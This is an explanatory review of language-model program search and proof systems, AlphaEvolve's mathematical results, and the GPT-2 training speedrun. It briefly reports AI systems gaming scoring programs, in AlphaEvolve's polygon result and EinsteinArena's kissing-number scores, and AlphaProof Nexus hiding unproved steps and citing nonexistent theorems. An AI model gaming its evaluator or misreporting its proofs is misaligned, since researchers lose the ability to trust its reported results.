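Hints written for one system can also make another perform worse. Both baselines did worse with ShinkaEvolve's expert prompt than with the minimal one. Gideoni and colleagues suspect its developers wrote the hints to correct mistakes ShinkaEvolve tends to make. A system that comes with its own prompt can therefore appear to search better than its rivals when its advantage comes only from the prompt.

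### A better formulation

For the uncertainty inequality, changing the search space mattered much more than the choice of search method. The problem concerns a function and its Fourier transform, which describes the function as a mixture of waves. Both must be symmetric, and neither may be positive at zero. Each has a smallest distance from zero beyond which it is never negative. The product of these two distances cannot fall below a certain constant, whose value nobody knows. Any suitable function gives an upper bound on the constant, so the task is to find a function with a small product.

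Mathematicians had built such functions by adding four polynomials with adjustable weights and multiplying the sum by a bell-shaped curve. AlphaEvolve used the same construction and lowered the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. ShinkaEvolve and both baselines also reached 0.3521, which suggests that using four polynomials cannot lower the bound much further.

Gideoni and colleagues allowed eight polynomials. In their usual form, the largest has a leading coefficient of 2^28, or about 268 million, which makes the calculations inaccurate. They therefore rescaled every polynomial to a leading coefficient of 1. With the same $20 budget, all three methods then found a bound of 0.3482. This improvement over 0.3521 is about 20 times the one the searches made with the original recipe.

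Restricting the search space had the opposite effect. Solutions to the minimum-overlap problem are step functions, and when Gideoni and colleagues allowed only ten steps, all three methods got 0.3824, worse than the record of 0.3809.

People had to make these changes because the evaluator accepted only functions of the specified form. Using more polynomials is a fairly routine idea, and a language model might well suggest it. But a system allowed to rewrite its own evaluator could also make the problem easier by mistake, so someone would have to check that the new version still measures the right thing.

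### Agents, competitions and optimization

Gideoni and colleagues then compared the methods on tasks other than mathematical bounds. One task was designing agent scaffolds, which are programs that call a language model several times and combine its answers. The searches scored each scaffold on the 30 questions from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, asking each question three times, and the test used the 2025 questions.

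The scaffolds from ShinkaEvolve, from an older system called ADAS and from independent sampling all lost more than 10% in accuracy between the validation set and the test set. A simple majority vote, which takes the model's most common answer after asking the same question five or ten times, lost about 5% and beat all of them on the test set. The searched scaffolds probably lost more than the majority vote because of the winner's curse, as the searches had picked scaffolds that were lucky on a small validation set. The 2025 questions may also have been harder, but that doesn't explain the difference in losses.

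Gideoni and colleagues evaluated the chosen scaffolds ten times and estimated a 49% probability that ShinkaEvolve's scaffold would beat the one from independent sampling. Re-evaluating the most promising candidates before choosing one helped more than using a better search procedure. With this step, independent sampling found a scaffold about as good as a ten-answer vote.

Results from Kaggle machine-learning competitions supported iteration more strongly. Each method had 24 hours for each of ten competitions. Sequential sampling beat AIDE, an evolutionary system designed for this purpose, on six of them, while independent sampling beat it on only two. Both sampling methods needed an extra step in which the model corrected its errors, because its first programs almost always crashed.

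On ALE-Bench LITE, a set of ten difficult optimization problems, each baseline beat ShinkaEvolve on eight. Each method could generate only 50 programs per problem, so ShinkaEvolve had little chance to benefit from what it found. It also used some of those 50 to edit existing files, whereas the baselines wrote a complete program each time.

### Proof search with larger budgets

Evolution could matter more on harder problems with more computation. AlphaEvolve did worse without evolution in Novikov and colleagues' ablations on matrix multiplication. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) provides another test, with budgets of hundreds of dollars per problem. Its system, AlphaProof Nexus, writes proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

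A proof is either complete or not, so an evolutionary search has little basis for choosing among unfinished ones. In the full version of AlphaProof Nexus, a cheaper language model therefore compares unfinished proofs and ranks them by plausibility, clarity and novelty. The system then favours promising ones as starting points. It can also send parts of a proof to AlphaProof, a specialised program trained to prove theorems in Lean.

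The full version solved 9 of 353 open problems from a catalogue of questions posed by Paul Erdős and his collaborators. Tsoukalas and colleagues then tried a basic version on those nine, and it solved them all. The basic version has no shared population, so each attempt revises its own proof using only Lean's error messages. In a detailed cost comparison on six of the problems, the full version cost between a half and a fifth as much as the basic one on two of the hardest, numbers 125 and 138, but about twice as much on the other four.

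The choice of problems favours the full version, which had already solved all nine, and excludes any problem that only the basic version could solve. The savings on the hard problems can't be credited to evolution alone, since the full version could also call AlphaProof. Giving the basic version access to AlphaProof made it more efficient on problem 125 too.

In the basic version, Tsoukalas and colleagues relied on many fairly short attempts. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) used the same language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, but let each attempt run much longer, with regular summaries of what had worked and failed. On five of the Erdős problems, one long attempt succeeded 82.5% of the time, at an average cost of $121 per success. The full AlphaProof Nexus succeeded 76% of the time at $317. On problem 125, however, all sixteen long attempts failed because Lean ran out of time, so the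 full version still does better on that problem.

Part of the improvement in h1 comes from tools that people designed. For example, the model can search Lean's mathematical library, while the basic version of AlphaProof Nexus has no dedicated tool for this. In a separate test on 100 competition problems, h1 solved 69, and another simple system with the same model and budget solved 18. Moalla and colleagues attribute such differences largely to how efficiently the model can edit a proof, check it and look things up.

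A larger comparison also favours a simple method, but it used different models. Adamczewski (2026), in *OEIS Open*, gave language models basic tools and a budget of $50 for each of 492 conjectures about integer sequences. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, resolved 147, while Tsoukalas and colleagues had reported 44 for AlphaProof Nexus at a similar cost per success. Opus 4.8 came out about three months after the model inside AlphaProof Nexus, so the difference is weak evidence about evolution. Tsoukalas and colleagues also checked whether their formal statements matched the original conjectures, but Adamczewski didn't. A more useful test, on 100 of the conjectures, gave the same models helper agents and a permanent memory, which made no difference.

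The simple methods in these experiments still learn from feedback. A proof attempt can go through hundreds of corrections, which is very different from generating complete proofs independently. Building on earlier work remains important, and the evidence is mainly against the need for a population of rival candidates with elaborate rules for choosing among them.

### Training the model during the search

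In AlphaEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, the model's weights stay fixed and only its prompts change. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) describes a simpler system with one small language model and a large database of programs. This system can also train the model during the search, using the scores of the model's own programs as rewards. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) describes TTT-Discover, which was developed at about the same time and always trains its model this way during the search.

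Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a model to raise its average reward. TTT-Discover needs only one excellent solution, so it gives the best programs most of the weight in training. Each program's weight is proportional to e^(βR), where R is its score and a larger β favours the best programs more strongly. If three programs score 1, 2 and 3 and β is 2, they receive about 1.6%, 11.7% and 86.7% of the total weight. The system also reuses earlier solutions as starting points, favouring those that have led to the best later results, with a bonus for ones it has rarely tried.

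Each run has 50 rounds of 512 programs, or 25,600 in total, and costs about $500. Yuksekgonul and colleagues gave independent sampling and OpenEvolve the same language model and number of samples. Lower is better throughout the table. The last column gives the running time of a graphics processor kernel in microseconds.

| Method | Minimum overlap | First autocorrelation | Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
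| Best human result | 0.380927 | 1.50973 | 1,371 |
| AlphaEvolve's best | 0.380924 | 1.50317 | – |
| OpenEvolve | 0.380965 | 1.50719 | – |
| Independent sampling | 0.380906 | 1.51004 | 5,390 |
| TTT-Discover | 0.380876 | 1.50287 | 1,161 |

Independent sampling beat AlphaEvolve's record on minimum overlap, which supports Gideoni and colleagues. On the kernel, however, 25,600 independent attempts produced nothing close to the best human program, while TTT-Discover beat that program by 15%. A fast kernel needs several changes that work together, so a method that can build on a partial improvement has a clear advantage. OpenEvolve's figures probably understate what it can do, because its prompts became so long that the model often had too little room to finish its answer.

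TTT-Discover's lead over independent sampling doesn't show how much the training contributed, because the system also reused earlier solutions. The details of how a system trains and searches also matter. ThetaEvolve also trains a small model, but TTT-Discover, using a model of the same size and fewer samples, reached 1.50525 on the first autocorrelation problem, compared with ThetaEvolve's 1.50681. ThetaEvolve later reached 1.50314, but only by starting from AlphaEvolve's solution.

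### Language models and random mutation

Evolutionary program search is much older than language models. In classical genetic programming, a computer alters programs at random and keeps those that score well. People must decide which alterations to allow, because changing single characters would take far too many tries. In a 300-character program where each character can be any of 95 symbols, a random one-character insertion would turn "Adam" into "AdamW" about once in 28,600 tries. Inserting a particular 30-character line in the right place would take more than 10^61 tries on average.

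The searches behind Lion and AutoML-Zero reduced this waste by inserting whole operations from a list, but they still chose each operation at random. A language model has learned from existing code which lines tend to belong together and what they are for, so it can replace an optimizer or add a suitable numerical method in one step, without needing a list.

Jeong and colleagues' results on CIFARTile give a rough idea of how much this knowledge helps. Random draws from a search space that a language model had designed did far better than evolution by random mutation, even though the evolutionary search started from a human-designed network. But the language model had already used up to 160 tests to find a good starting design, so its prior knowledge does not explain the whole difference.

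If a language model only supplied random variation in valid code, a more capable model would not help. Larger models brought no benefit in FunSearch, but they did in AlphaEvolve, and *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* measures the difference on an autocorrelation problem. Its team ran 50 experiments with a cheap model and 20 with a stronger one that cost about 15 times as much per input token and 30 times as much per output token. The cheap model needed about twice as many calls to reach the same quality but still cost less overall, at a few dollars in total.

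The cheap model was not good enough for a harder problem, which was to make Nikodym sets as small as possible. A Nikodym set is a set of points in a finite grid-like space. Every point of the space must have a line through it that lies entirely in the set, except perhaps at that point. The cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions. Similarly, in proof search, the basic system built by Tsoukalas and colleagues solved none of the nine Erdős problems when it used smaller models.

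*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* also reports that runs using only strong models sometimes did worse than runs that occasionally used a cheap one. This may be because a different model, even a weaker one, suggests different approaches. Some randomness is therefore still useful when the model proposing candidates has a lot of knowledge.

### How far the label fits

Like brute force, independent sampling from a language model tests many candidates and chooses by score, but most of the candidates are sensible attempts that use methods people developed over decades. So when simple sampling does as well as an evolutionary system, that is weak evidence that blind trial and error works. The credit belongs less to the evolutionary procedure and more to the knowledge in the model and the people who formulated the problem.

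TTT-Discover's work on the first autocorrelation problem shows how a search can use a language model's knowledge. Early programs used standard gradient methods and reached about 1.510. Most of the progress from there to 1.504 came from linear programming, following an idea in an earlier human paper. Later programs improved on this by focusing on the few constraints that were close to their limits. The kernel contest's organisers judged that TTT-Discover used much the same strategy as the best human entries but carried it out better.

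The search programs that AlphaEvolve's language models write do use brute force. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* explains that a call to the model takes far more compute than scoring one construction, so it is more efficient to have a single call produce a program that tests millions of them.

Writing programs also steers a search towards simple, regular objects. For example, one problem is to connect 50 points with as many lines as possible without creating a triangle or a loop of four. There are about 10^369 ways to connect 50 points. The best one, called the Hoffman–Singleton graph, is so symmetric that a short program can describe it, while most of the others have no short description. Classical genetic programming has this advantage too, without a language model.

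These systems still need many attempts and a strict evaluator because the model's knowledge is unreliable. Tsoukalas and colleagues found that their system often moved the whole difficulty of a problem into one unproved step, even when prompted not to. It also relied on nonexistent theorems that it presented as published. Lean doesn't accept a proof with such gaps, however plausible it looks.

But the same system can also respond to a failure by identifying what went wrong. Problem 125 concerns two sets of numbers, one defined by digits in base 3 and the other by digits in base 4. When AlphaProof failed to prove the central claim in one attempt, the language model assessed the claim as too large for one step and divided it into smaller ones, including finding powers of 3 and 4 that nearly coincide. AlphaProof then proved all the parts. Nothing in a blind search would have directed it toward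 such powers.

The success rate per attempt is a practical measure of how far a search is from brute force. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gave several models $300 per problem to solve 68 open Erdős problems, and only the newest model solved any. It succeeded about 3% of the time, so the expected cost of a solution was roughly $10,000. A generator of random proofs would have had practically no chance at any affordable budget.

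## How mathematicians judge AlphaEvolve's results

Anyone can check that a new construction beats the old record, but the record alone doesn't show whether mathematicians learned anything from it. The best evidence on this comes from *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, a November 2025 study that tested AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. Bogdan Georgiev and Adam Zsolt Wagner of Google DeepMind wrote it with two university mathematicians, Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown and Terence Tao of UCLA, a Fields medalist.

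### The 67-problem study

The team took its problems from the mathematical literature, mainly from analysis, combinatorics and geometry, and included some that were already solved. Most ask for the best possible value of some quantity. An example, such as a dense arrangement of points, proves that the best value is at least as good as the example's. AlphaEvolve produces such examples, but it could not show that nothing better exists.

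Preparing a problem took up to a few hours on average. The team usually asked AlphaEvolve for programs that search for a solution of one fixed size. In "generalizer mode", a program instead had to construct a solution for any size n, and its score was an average over many sizes. These programs generalised better when the team showed AlphaEvolve its earlier solutions only for small n.

Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (April 2026) reports that AlphaEvolve improved slightly on the best known solution for 23 of 67 problems, matched it for 36 and fell short on the other eight. For some of the matches, no improvement was possible because mathematicians had already proved the known solution optimal.

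At least one of the 23 improvements was larger. It was on the second autocorrelation inequality. This problem concerns two numbers drawn independently from the same distribution, and how close the distribution of their sum can come to being flat. A perfectly flat distribution would score 1, and the record was 0.889. AlphaEvolve reached 0.896 in a quick experiment, and two other researchers, Boyer and Li, then reached 0.902 using gradient methods. When the team ran AlphaEvolve for longer, it also turned to gradient methods and eventually reached 0.961. That closed about 65% of the distance between the old record and 1, though the true maximum may be lower than 1.

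### What AlphaEvolve was good at

AlphaEvolve did best when small improvements to a solution produced small improvements in its score. One problem was to find how many equal cylinders can all touch one another. A count of touching cylinders doesn't change when cylinders get closer without touching, so the team based the score on the distances between them. This made the search faster and more successful. AlphaEvolve did badly in analytic number theory, where it made little use of the problems' structure even with expert hints.

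The team concludes that AlphaEvolve excels at finding constructions that were within reach of current mathematics but that nobody had taken the time to find. It is probably the wrong tool where progress needs a deep new idea. The team says experts could probably have obtained some of the improvements with ordinary methods. Gómez-Serrano told Quanta Magazine that an expert might have needed a few months for any one of them, while he and his colleagues, who were not experts in many of the fields, took a day or two.

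Human knowledge still mattered a great deal in the search for difference bases. A difference basis is a set of whole numbers whose differences include every number from 1 to n. For example, the differences between 0, 1, 4 and 6 cover 1 to 6. The aim is to make the square of the set's size, divided by n, as small as possible. For this set it is 16/6, or about 2.67. The record was 2.6571, which AlphaEvolve could not beat unaided. It reached 2.6390 after the team supplied code for Singer difference sets, a known algebraic construction.

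On another problem, AlphaEvolve found good arrangements for particular cases more easily than a general rule. The goal is to place n thin triangles, each leaning in a slightly different direction, so that together they cover as little area as possible. The mathematician Keich had found a rule that numbers the triangles and places each one using the binary digits of its number. For fixed values of n, AlphaEvolve beat Keich's arrangement within one or two hours and without hints, but most of its arrangements looked irregular. When the team asked for a rule that works for every n, AlphaEvolve's rules did worse than Keich's, especially for large n. It produced competitive rules only after the team gave it a hint describing Keich's construction. It then extended that construction to values of n that are not powers of two.

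### A loophole in a scoring program

In one experiment, the team looked for convex polygons in which every corner has four other corners at exactly the same distance from it. Computers usually store distances with limited precision, so the first scoring program treated distances as equal if they agreed to many decimal places. AlphaEvolve produced a polygon that scored well but didn't solve the problem, because many of its corners were at almost the same point. If four corners lie within a trillionth of a unit of one another, their distances from any other corner differ by at most a trillionth, and the program counted them as equal.

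Tao (2025) explains in the blog post *math discovery at scale* that the team learned to close such loopholes by calculating exactly, or by calculating upper and lower limits and using the less favourable one. It applied the same principle to the moving sofa problem, which asks for the largest shape that can get around a corner in a corridor. AlphaEvolve described the sofa's movement as a list of positions, so between two positions the sofa could in theory pass through the wall. The scoring program therefore counted only the parts that provably stayed inside the corridor at all times. With this rule, AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known sofa and found new designs for a three-dimensional version.

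Writing a scoring program that a search cannot exploit took considerable human effort. In mathematics, a careful enough evaluator can rule out false successes completely, which no proxy task for a network component can do.

### Kakeya sets: machines found the pattern and the proof

Several of AlphaEvolve's constructions led to new mathematics. One concerns Kakeya sets in a finite grid, where coordinates run from 0 to p − 1 for some prime p and wrap around like the hours on a clock. A Kakeya set contains a complete line in every direction, and the aim is to use as few points as possible. The smallest such set in the 3 × 3 grid has seven of the nine points.

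In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve used its generalizer mode to find a way to construct a set for every prime p that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. The set has at most p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8 points, which for p = 5 is 53 of the grid's 125. The improvement is tiny, because the best earlier result had the same first two terms and only a less precise remaining term. Deep Think, a reasoning system built on Google's Gemini model, derived the formula and proved it. The team compared the formula with the actual sizes of the sets for several primes. AlphaProof then produced a formal version of the proof, which Lean checked.

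In four dimensions, Deep Think's proof revealed a connection with elliptic curves, a class of equations studied in number theory. The connection explains why the size of the set has no simple formula. A machine therefore supplied a real explanation, although people had to check the proof by hand because it was too difficult for AlphaProof. The construction turned out to be essentially one that Bukh and Chao had already published in a paper. The team had not given AlphaEvolve that paper and doesn't know whether the language model had seen it in training.

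### Two papers by Tao

AlphaEvolve built Nikodym sets, which need a line through every point of the grid, by starting with the whole grid and removing complicated curved surfaces. Deep Think had difficulty analysing these surfaces, so the mathematicians simplified them by hand. They then found that removing points at random would have worked better, which Tao calls an obvious thing to try in retrospect.

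AlphaEvolve's sets therefore did worse than a random baseline, but they led Tao to combine the algebraic and random methods. He removed randomly chosen surfaces of a simple kind and repaired the result, which beat both earlier constructions. A proof produced entirely by humans shows that in three dimensions, for large p, the new sets leave out about 2.44 p² ln p of the p³ points.

In a related experiment, AlphaEvolve did better after it was told what result was possible. For two-dimensional grids whose side q is the square of a prime, mathematicians knew of Nikodym sets that leave out about q^1.5 points. Without a hint, AlphaEvolve found only sets that leave out about q ln q. When q is 10,201, these numbers are 1.03 million and 94,000, ignoring constant factors. The team then told AlphaEvolve that q^1.5 was possible, without saying how, and ran it again. It immediately found sets that left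 out a fixed fraction of q^1.5 points, and eventually found several that matched the known result.

Tao's other paper came from the arithmetic Kakeya problem. The problem is to determine how unpredictable one combination of two random whole numbers, such as their difference, can be when certain other combinations are fairly predictable. AlphaEvolve proposed bell-shaped distributions, which it often tried because they are the answer to many well-known problems. They were not quite optimal here, but they slightly improved the known bounds. Tao noticed how well they did and used the idea to prove what happens as the fractions in the combinations become more complicated. TagTeam, an archive of blog feeds, lists his posts on the two subjects, dated 12 and 19 November 2025.

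### Hypercubes that nobody was looking for

The most surprising case concerns the orderings of a deck of cards. Quanta Magazine describes a network that starts from the deck's original order, with each arrow swapping two cards. One ordering counts as smaller than another if arrows lead from the first to the second, and those two orderings and all the ones between them form a Bruhat interval. For three cards, the interval from 213 to 321 also contains 231 and 312. These four orderings form a square because the arrows lead from 213 to 321 through either 231 or 312.

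For larger decks, these intervals are usually very complicated. Five mathematicians, including Jordan Ellenberg and Geordie Williamson, wanted intervals with a large d-invariant, a measure of complexity that appears in many areas of mathematics. In October 2025, Ellenberg asked Wagner to run AlphaEvolve on the problem overnight, and it produced a program of about 50 lines.

While the group tried to understand the program, Ellenberg realised it shrank to about five lines when the number of cards was a power of two. The group then analysed the short version and found that its intervals were large hypercubes, which extend the square and the cube to higher dimensions. Mathematicians had studied these networks for decades without noticing this. The group described the result in a January 2026 preprint.

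AlphaEvolve's score did not reward hypercubes over other intervals with the same d-invariant. People were able to recognise the hypercube structure because the program was short enough to read.

### The kissing number in 11 dimensions

AlphaEvolve's kissing-number result is a more typical record. It raised the lower bound from 592 spheres to 593, and the upper bound is 868.

The team fixed the number of spheres and placed each centre at distance 2 from the origin, so every sphere of radius 1 touched the central one. Two spheres overlap if the distance d between their centres is less than 2, and each overlapping pair added a penalty of 2 − d. In the plane, for example, six circles fit with no penalty, while seven evenly spaced circles have neighbouring centres 1.74 apart, for a total penalty of 1.85. AlphaEvolve looked for programs that reduced the total to almost zero for 593 spheres. Once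 the penalty is below about 10^−20, a short argument proves that an exact arrangement exists.

The record lasted less than a year. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes EinsteinArena, a public website where AI agents submit solutions, see the best ones so far and discuss them. On 8 April 2026, one participant submitted a new arrangement with very slight overlaps. Another agent found the official score awkward to minimise and replaced it with a sum of squares, which a standard algorithm can reduce quickly. The overlaps became too small for ordinary computer arithmetic to measure, and the company running the site had to improve its scoring program overnight, according to Together AI's *EinsteinArena* (2026).

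The agents then noticed that the numbers describing the angles between spheres were almost exactly whole numbers. Rounding them gave a provably valid arrangement of 594 spheres. The same technique soon produced arrangements of up to 600. An agent compared these and found that they all shared 496 spheres in a highly regular pattern, so it looked for more arrangements with a similar algebraic structure. By 11 April the record was 604. *New lower bounds for kissing numbers in dimensions 25–31* (2026), published in September, still gives that figure.

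According to Bianchi and colleagues, the advance began with a different kind of arrangement from AlphaEvolve's 593 spheres, which seem to have contributed little beyond a number to beat. The agents made most of their progress after recognising a pattern. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report in *Large-Scale Autonomous Discovery of Kissing Number Constructions* that another group of agents, The Station, has since proved theorems about the structure of 604-sphere arrangements.

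A gain of one sphere can also come with an explanation. Yang and colleagues used an AI research system to raise the record in 25 dimensions from 197,579 to 197,580. The system found that a layer of 552 spheres can move as a unit, with the distances between them unchanged, and that this makes room for one more. In 12 dimensions, *Structure of kissing arrangements in R^12* (2026) describes using the geometry of known arrangements to choose a good starting point for a numerical search, which led to an arrangement of 841 spheres. All these results gained one sphere, but only the later two showed mathematicians where the extra space came from.

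EinsteinArena had 15 active problems in May 2026, and its agents had also beaten AlphaEvolve on nine of them. Some of the gains were tiny, such as the rise from 2.365832133 to 2.365832255 for 21 circles in a rectangle. The gain was much larger on a problem connected with the prime number theorem, where the score rose from 0.921 to 0.995.

### The verdicts

In *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* (June 2025), Ernest Davis doubted that results like 593 matter much. Davis, a computer scientist at New York University who points out that he is not a mathematician, was writing before the larger study. He contrasted the 593 spheres with Mikhail Ganzhinov's 592, which takes up one paragraph of a 26-page paper on geometric symmetry that also set records in 10 and 14 dimensions. Davis thought Ganzhinov's approach was more interesting and more likely to lead to further results.

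Davis was largely right about the kissing number, but his wider doubts have held up less well. He questioned the value of AlphaEvolve's 4×4 matrix method because it needed complex numbers, and people soon removed that requirement. He had also seen no expert who was excited by the mathematical results, but the Nikodym and Bruhat results have since excited some. He asked DeepMind to publish the problems on which AlphaEvolve had not improved the record, and the November study did so.

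The mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve make fairly modest claims for it. Tao writes that it often did about as well as an expert might with traditional optimization software, and that its advantages are that it works at scale and is easy to adapt to new problems. Its output can also be easier to interpret. On one problem about functions, AlphaEvolve found the exact formula of the best function, where a conventional method would have returned a long list of numbers.

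AlphaEvolve did not disprove any major conjecture. Tao suggests that the conjectures may be true, or that AlphaEvolve may have tried only the obvious counterexamples, which specialists had already tested privately without reporting the failures. He thinks recording such failures systematically would be useful. In April 2026 he told Quanta Magazine that AI models are very good at going through long lists of problems for "low-hanging fruit", but that their successes are scattered among many unreported failures.

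Williamson values being able to do an experiment in 20 minutes that would have taken him two weeks, though he adds that "most of the time it doesn't work". Ellenberg emphasises that the group had asked AlphaEvolve for something else and recognised the hypercubes only by thinking about the output. Nicolás Libedinsky, another member of the group, was more impressed and said that a human who had worked the way AlphaEvolve did would be extremely creative.

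Georgiev and Wagner work for the company that built AlphaEvolve, and the others chose to work with it, so they are not neutral. But their accounts include its failures, and they agree with Davis that a record is worth most when somebody can explain it. They disagree mainly about how often AlphaEvolve's output makes an explanation possible, and nobody has counted. In the cases described here, it did so several times in 67 problems and once more in the Bruhat experiment.

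### Proofs by reasoning models

AlphaEvolve produces examples, but most of mathematics consists of proofs. For example, the sixth problem of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, asks for the smallest number of tiles that can cover a grid in a certain way. The leading language models trained to reason at length solved the other five problems but not this one. AlphaEvolve found the best arrangement by generalising from small grids, but it could not prove that the arrangement was the best.

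Within months, reasoning models were helping with proofs in research. In October 2025, Ernest Ryu of UCLA used ChatGPT to work on a question that had been open since 1983. He wanted to know whether Yurii Nesterov's form of gradient descent with momentum always settles on a best value. ChatGPT kept producing incorrect proofs, but some of the steps were sound, so Ryu checked each attempt and put the correct parts into the next prompt. He had a proof of a simplified version after about 12 hours of work and the full proof a few days later. He considers it good enough for a top journal in his field.

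Ravi Vakil of Stanford and two colleagues noticed that certain geometric spaces behave in a regular way much sooner than theory predicted. They asked two systems built on Gemini to prove a simple case. Vakil says the proof made a hidden structure clear, which let the mathematicians see how a much more general argument should work. They sketched that argument, and the model filled in the details. They could check the proof line by line. Their preprint appeared in January 2026.

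First Proof, a challenge in February 2026, gave AI systems a week to answer ten research questions that were unlikely to be in their training data. The systems answered more than half, with varying amounts of human help. Quanta Magazine doesn't explain how anyone verified the answers. The nine Erdős proofs by AlphaProof Nexus, described in the previous section, are more reliable because they were checked in Lean, but people must still make sure that each formal statement matches the original question.

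These results suggest that machines can contribute understanding as well as search. In the Nikodym and Bruhat cases, a program produced an object and mathematicians saw why it was interesting. In Vakil's case, the machine's proof contained the explanation, and mathematicians generalised it. When Quanta asked about credit, Vakil wondered whether the idea was "due to us" or "due to the model" and did not settle the question. He believes he would have found a proof himself given enough time, though perhaps a clumsier one.

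## GPT-2 speedruns: how far small changes compound

A speedrun is a public contest to train a small model to a fixed quality in the least time on fixed hardware. A change that makes training 1% faster rarely attracts much notice elsewhere, but in a speedrun it can set a record, and the next contestant builds on it. The best-documented speedrun began in 2024 and is based on the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Contestants have cut the training time from 45 minutes to less than 90 seconds.

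### The rules

In *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024), contestants use eight NVIDIA H100 processors to train a language model on FineWeb, a collection of web text, until it reaches a loss of 3.28 or less on about 10.5 million tokens of validation text. A loss of 3.28 corresponds to giving the correct next token a probability of about 3.8%. The target comes from the researcher Andrej Karpathy's copy of GPT-2, which had 124 million weights and reached that loss after training for 45 minutes on 10 billion tokens.

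Contestants may change the architecture, the optimizer, the batch size and almost anything else, but not the stream of training text. They also may not use extra compiler settings, some of which save a few seconds of training but need more than half an hour of untimed preparation. One contestant replaced the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, and nearly halved the model's vocabulary. That run took 2.77 minutes when the record was 2.99, but it did not count because it changed the tokens.

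Because the loss varies between training runs, a contestant must submit enough runs to show, at a significance level of 1%, that the average loss meets the target of 3.28. The test compares the margin below the target with the uncertainty of the average, which is the standard deviation of the runs divided by the square root of their number. Suppose the runs average 3.279 with a standard deviation of 0.001. Ten runs would pass, because the margin is 3.2 times the uncertainty and the test requires 2.8. Five runs would fail, because the margin is only 2.2 times the uncertainty and the test requires 3.7.

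### The main records

The table lists the main early records from Jordan's history of the contest. The speed-up is the previous record time divided by the new one. Many records contain several changes, so the third column gives only the main kinds.

| Record | Main changes | Kind | New time (minutes) | Minutes saved | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Tuned step size, rotary embeddings | Optimizer, architecture | 31.4 | 13.6 | 1.43 |
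| 3 | Muon | Optimizer | 24.9 | 6.5 | 1.26 |
| 4 | Improved Muon | Optimizer | 22.3 | 2.6 | 1.12 |
| 5 | Squared ReLU, rescaled queries and keys | Architecture | 15.2 | 7.1 | 1.47 |
| 6 | Muon's calculations shared among processors | Systems | 13.1 | 2.1 | 1.16 |
| 8 | Separate weights for reading and predicting tokens | Architecture | 10.8 | 1.2 | 1.11 |
| 9 | Extra connections between layers, capped outputs | Architecture | 8.2 | 2.6 | 1.32 |
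| 10 | 16-bit numbers passed between layers | Precision | 7.8 | 0.4 | 1.05 |
| 12 | FlexAttention, much longer stretches of text | Architecture, systems, data handling | 5.03 | 2.17 | 1.43 |
| 15 | Rearranged value embeddings, faster code | Architecture, systems | 3.95 | 0.46 | 1.12 |
| 19 | 8-bit numbers in the output layer | Precision | 3.14 | 0.26 | 1.08 |
| 21 | Smaller batches | Data handling | 2.93 | 0.06 | 1.02 |

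Rotary embeddings encode a token's position by rotating its query and key. FlexAttention is a PyTorch tool for computing attention efficiently when each token attends only to chosen parts of the text. Value embeddings are extra learned numbers for each token that the network mixes into the values in its attention layers.

Most of these changes applied existing ideas. METR (2026), an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, classified the first 77 records with the help of a language model. Among the first 20, it counted only Muon as an invention of the contest. Rotary embeddings and rescaled queries and keys came from the literature, as did squared ReLU, which the Primer search had found. In record 9, the cap on the outputs came from Google's Gemma 2 model, and some of the extra connections were based on a 2024 paper.

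The record stayed near three minutes until July 2025. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, it then fell to 2 minutes 20 seconds by autumn, and many of the changes had not appeared elsewhere. METR (2026) counted 82 records by April 2026, which together made training 33 times faster. In June, Wang (2026) reported that the AI group Recursive had lowered the time from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds, which makes the total speed-up about 35-fold.

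### How the gains multiply

The total speed-up is the product of the individual ones. For the first three improvements, it is (45/31.4) × (31.4/24.9) × (24.9/22.3). The intermediate times cancel, leaving 45/22.3, or 2.02. Because each speed-up is a ratio, saving half a minute is a much larger improvement when the record is two minutes than when it is 45.

The first of the 82 records is the baseline, so there were 81 improvements. The 81st root of the 33-fold total speedup is 1.044, an average gain of 4.4% per improvement. But the gains shrank over time. The first 18 improvements together made training 14.3 times as fast, or about 16% each. The other 63 cut the training time by a further 57%, according to METR, and none of them cut it by more than 8%. Together they made training 2.3 times as fast, an average gain of 1.3% each.

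Added together, 63 gains of that size would come to 85%. Because each one applies to an already faster program, they compound to 133%. At this rate, speed doubles about every 52 records.

The five largest improvements were records 2, 3, 5, 9 and 12. Together they made training 5.0 times faster, and the other 76 made it a further 6.6 times faster. Large and small steps contributed almost equally, but the large ones came in the first six months and mostly brought an old baseline up to date. Record 2 came partly from setting the step size properly. Baselines with badly set step sizes also made several optimizers look better than they were.

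METR's classification by origin supports this reading. Up to March 2026, when the total speedup was 31-fold, ideas copied from elsewhere contributed a factor of 6.7, adapted ideas 3.0 and invented ones 1.6. Muon contributed a factor of 1.26 to the last of these, so all the other inventions together made training about 1.3 times as fast. But inventions became more common, rising from one in the first 20 records to a third of the later ones.

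METR also judged how obvious each change was. Shallow and moderate changes together gave a speedup of about 21 times, which leaves a factor of about 1.5 for deeper ones. These ratings cover only the contestant's work, not the work behind the idea. Record 12, for example, came mostly from switching to FlexAttention, a sophisticated tool that others had spent a long time building. Shallow changes can therefore produce large gains in a contest when researchers elsewhere have already supplied the insight.

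### Learning from less text

The categories also contribute unequally. If each of the first 21 records counts only towards its main category, with record 12 under architecture, the architectural changes multiply to a speedup of about 4.9 times, the changes to Muon to 1.4 times, and pure systems work to about 1.3 times. These figures leave out record 2 and the last three records, which mix several kinds of change.

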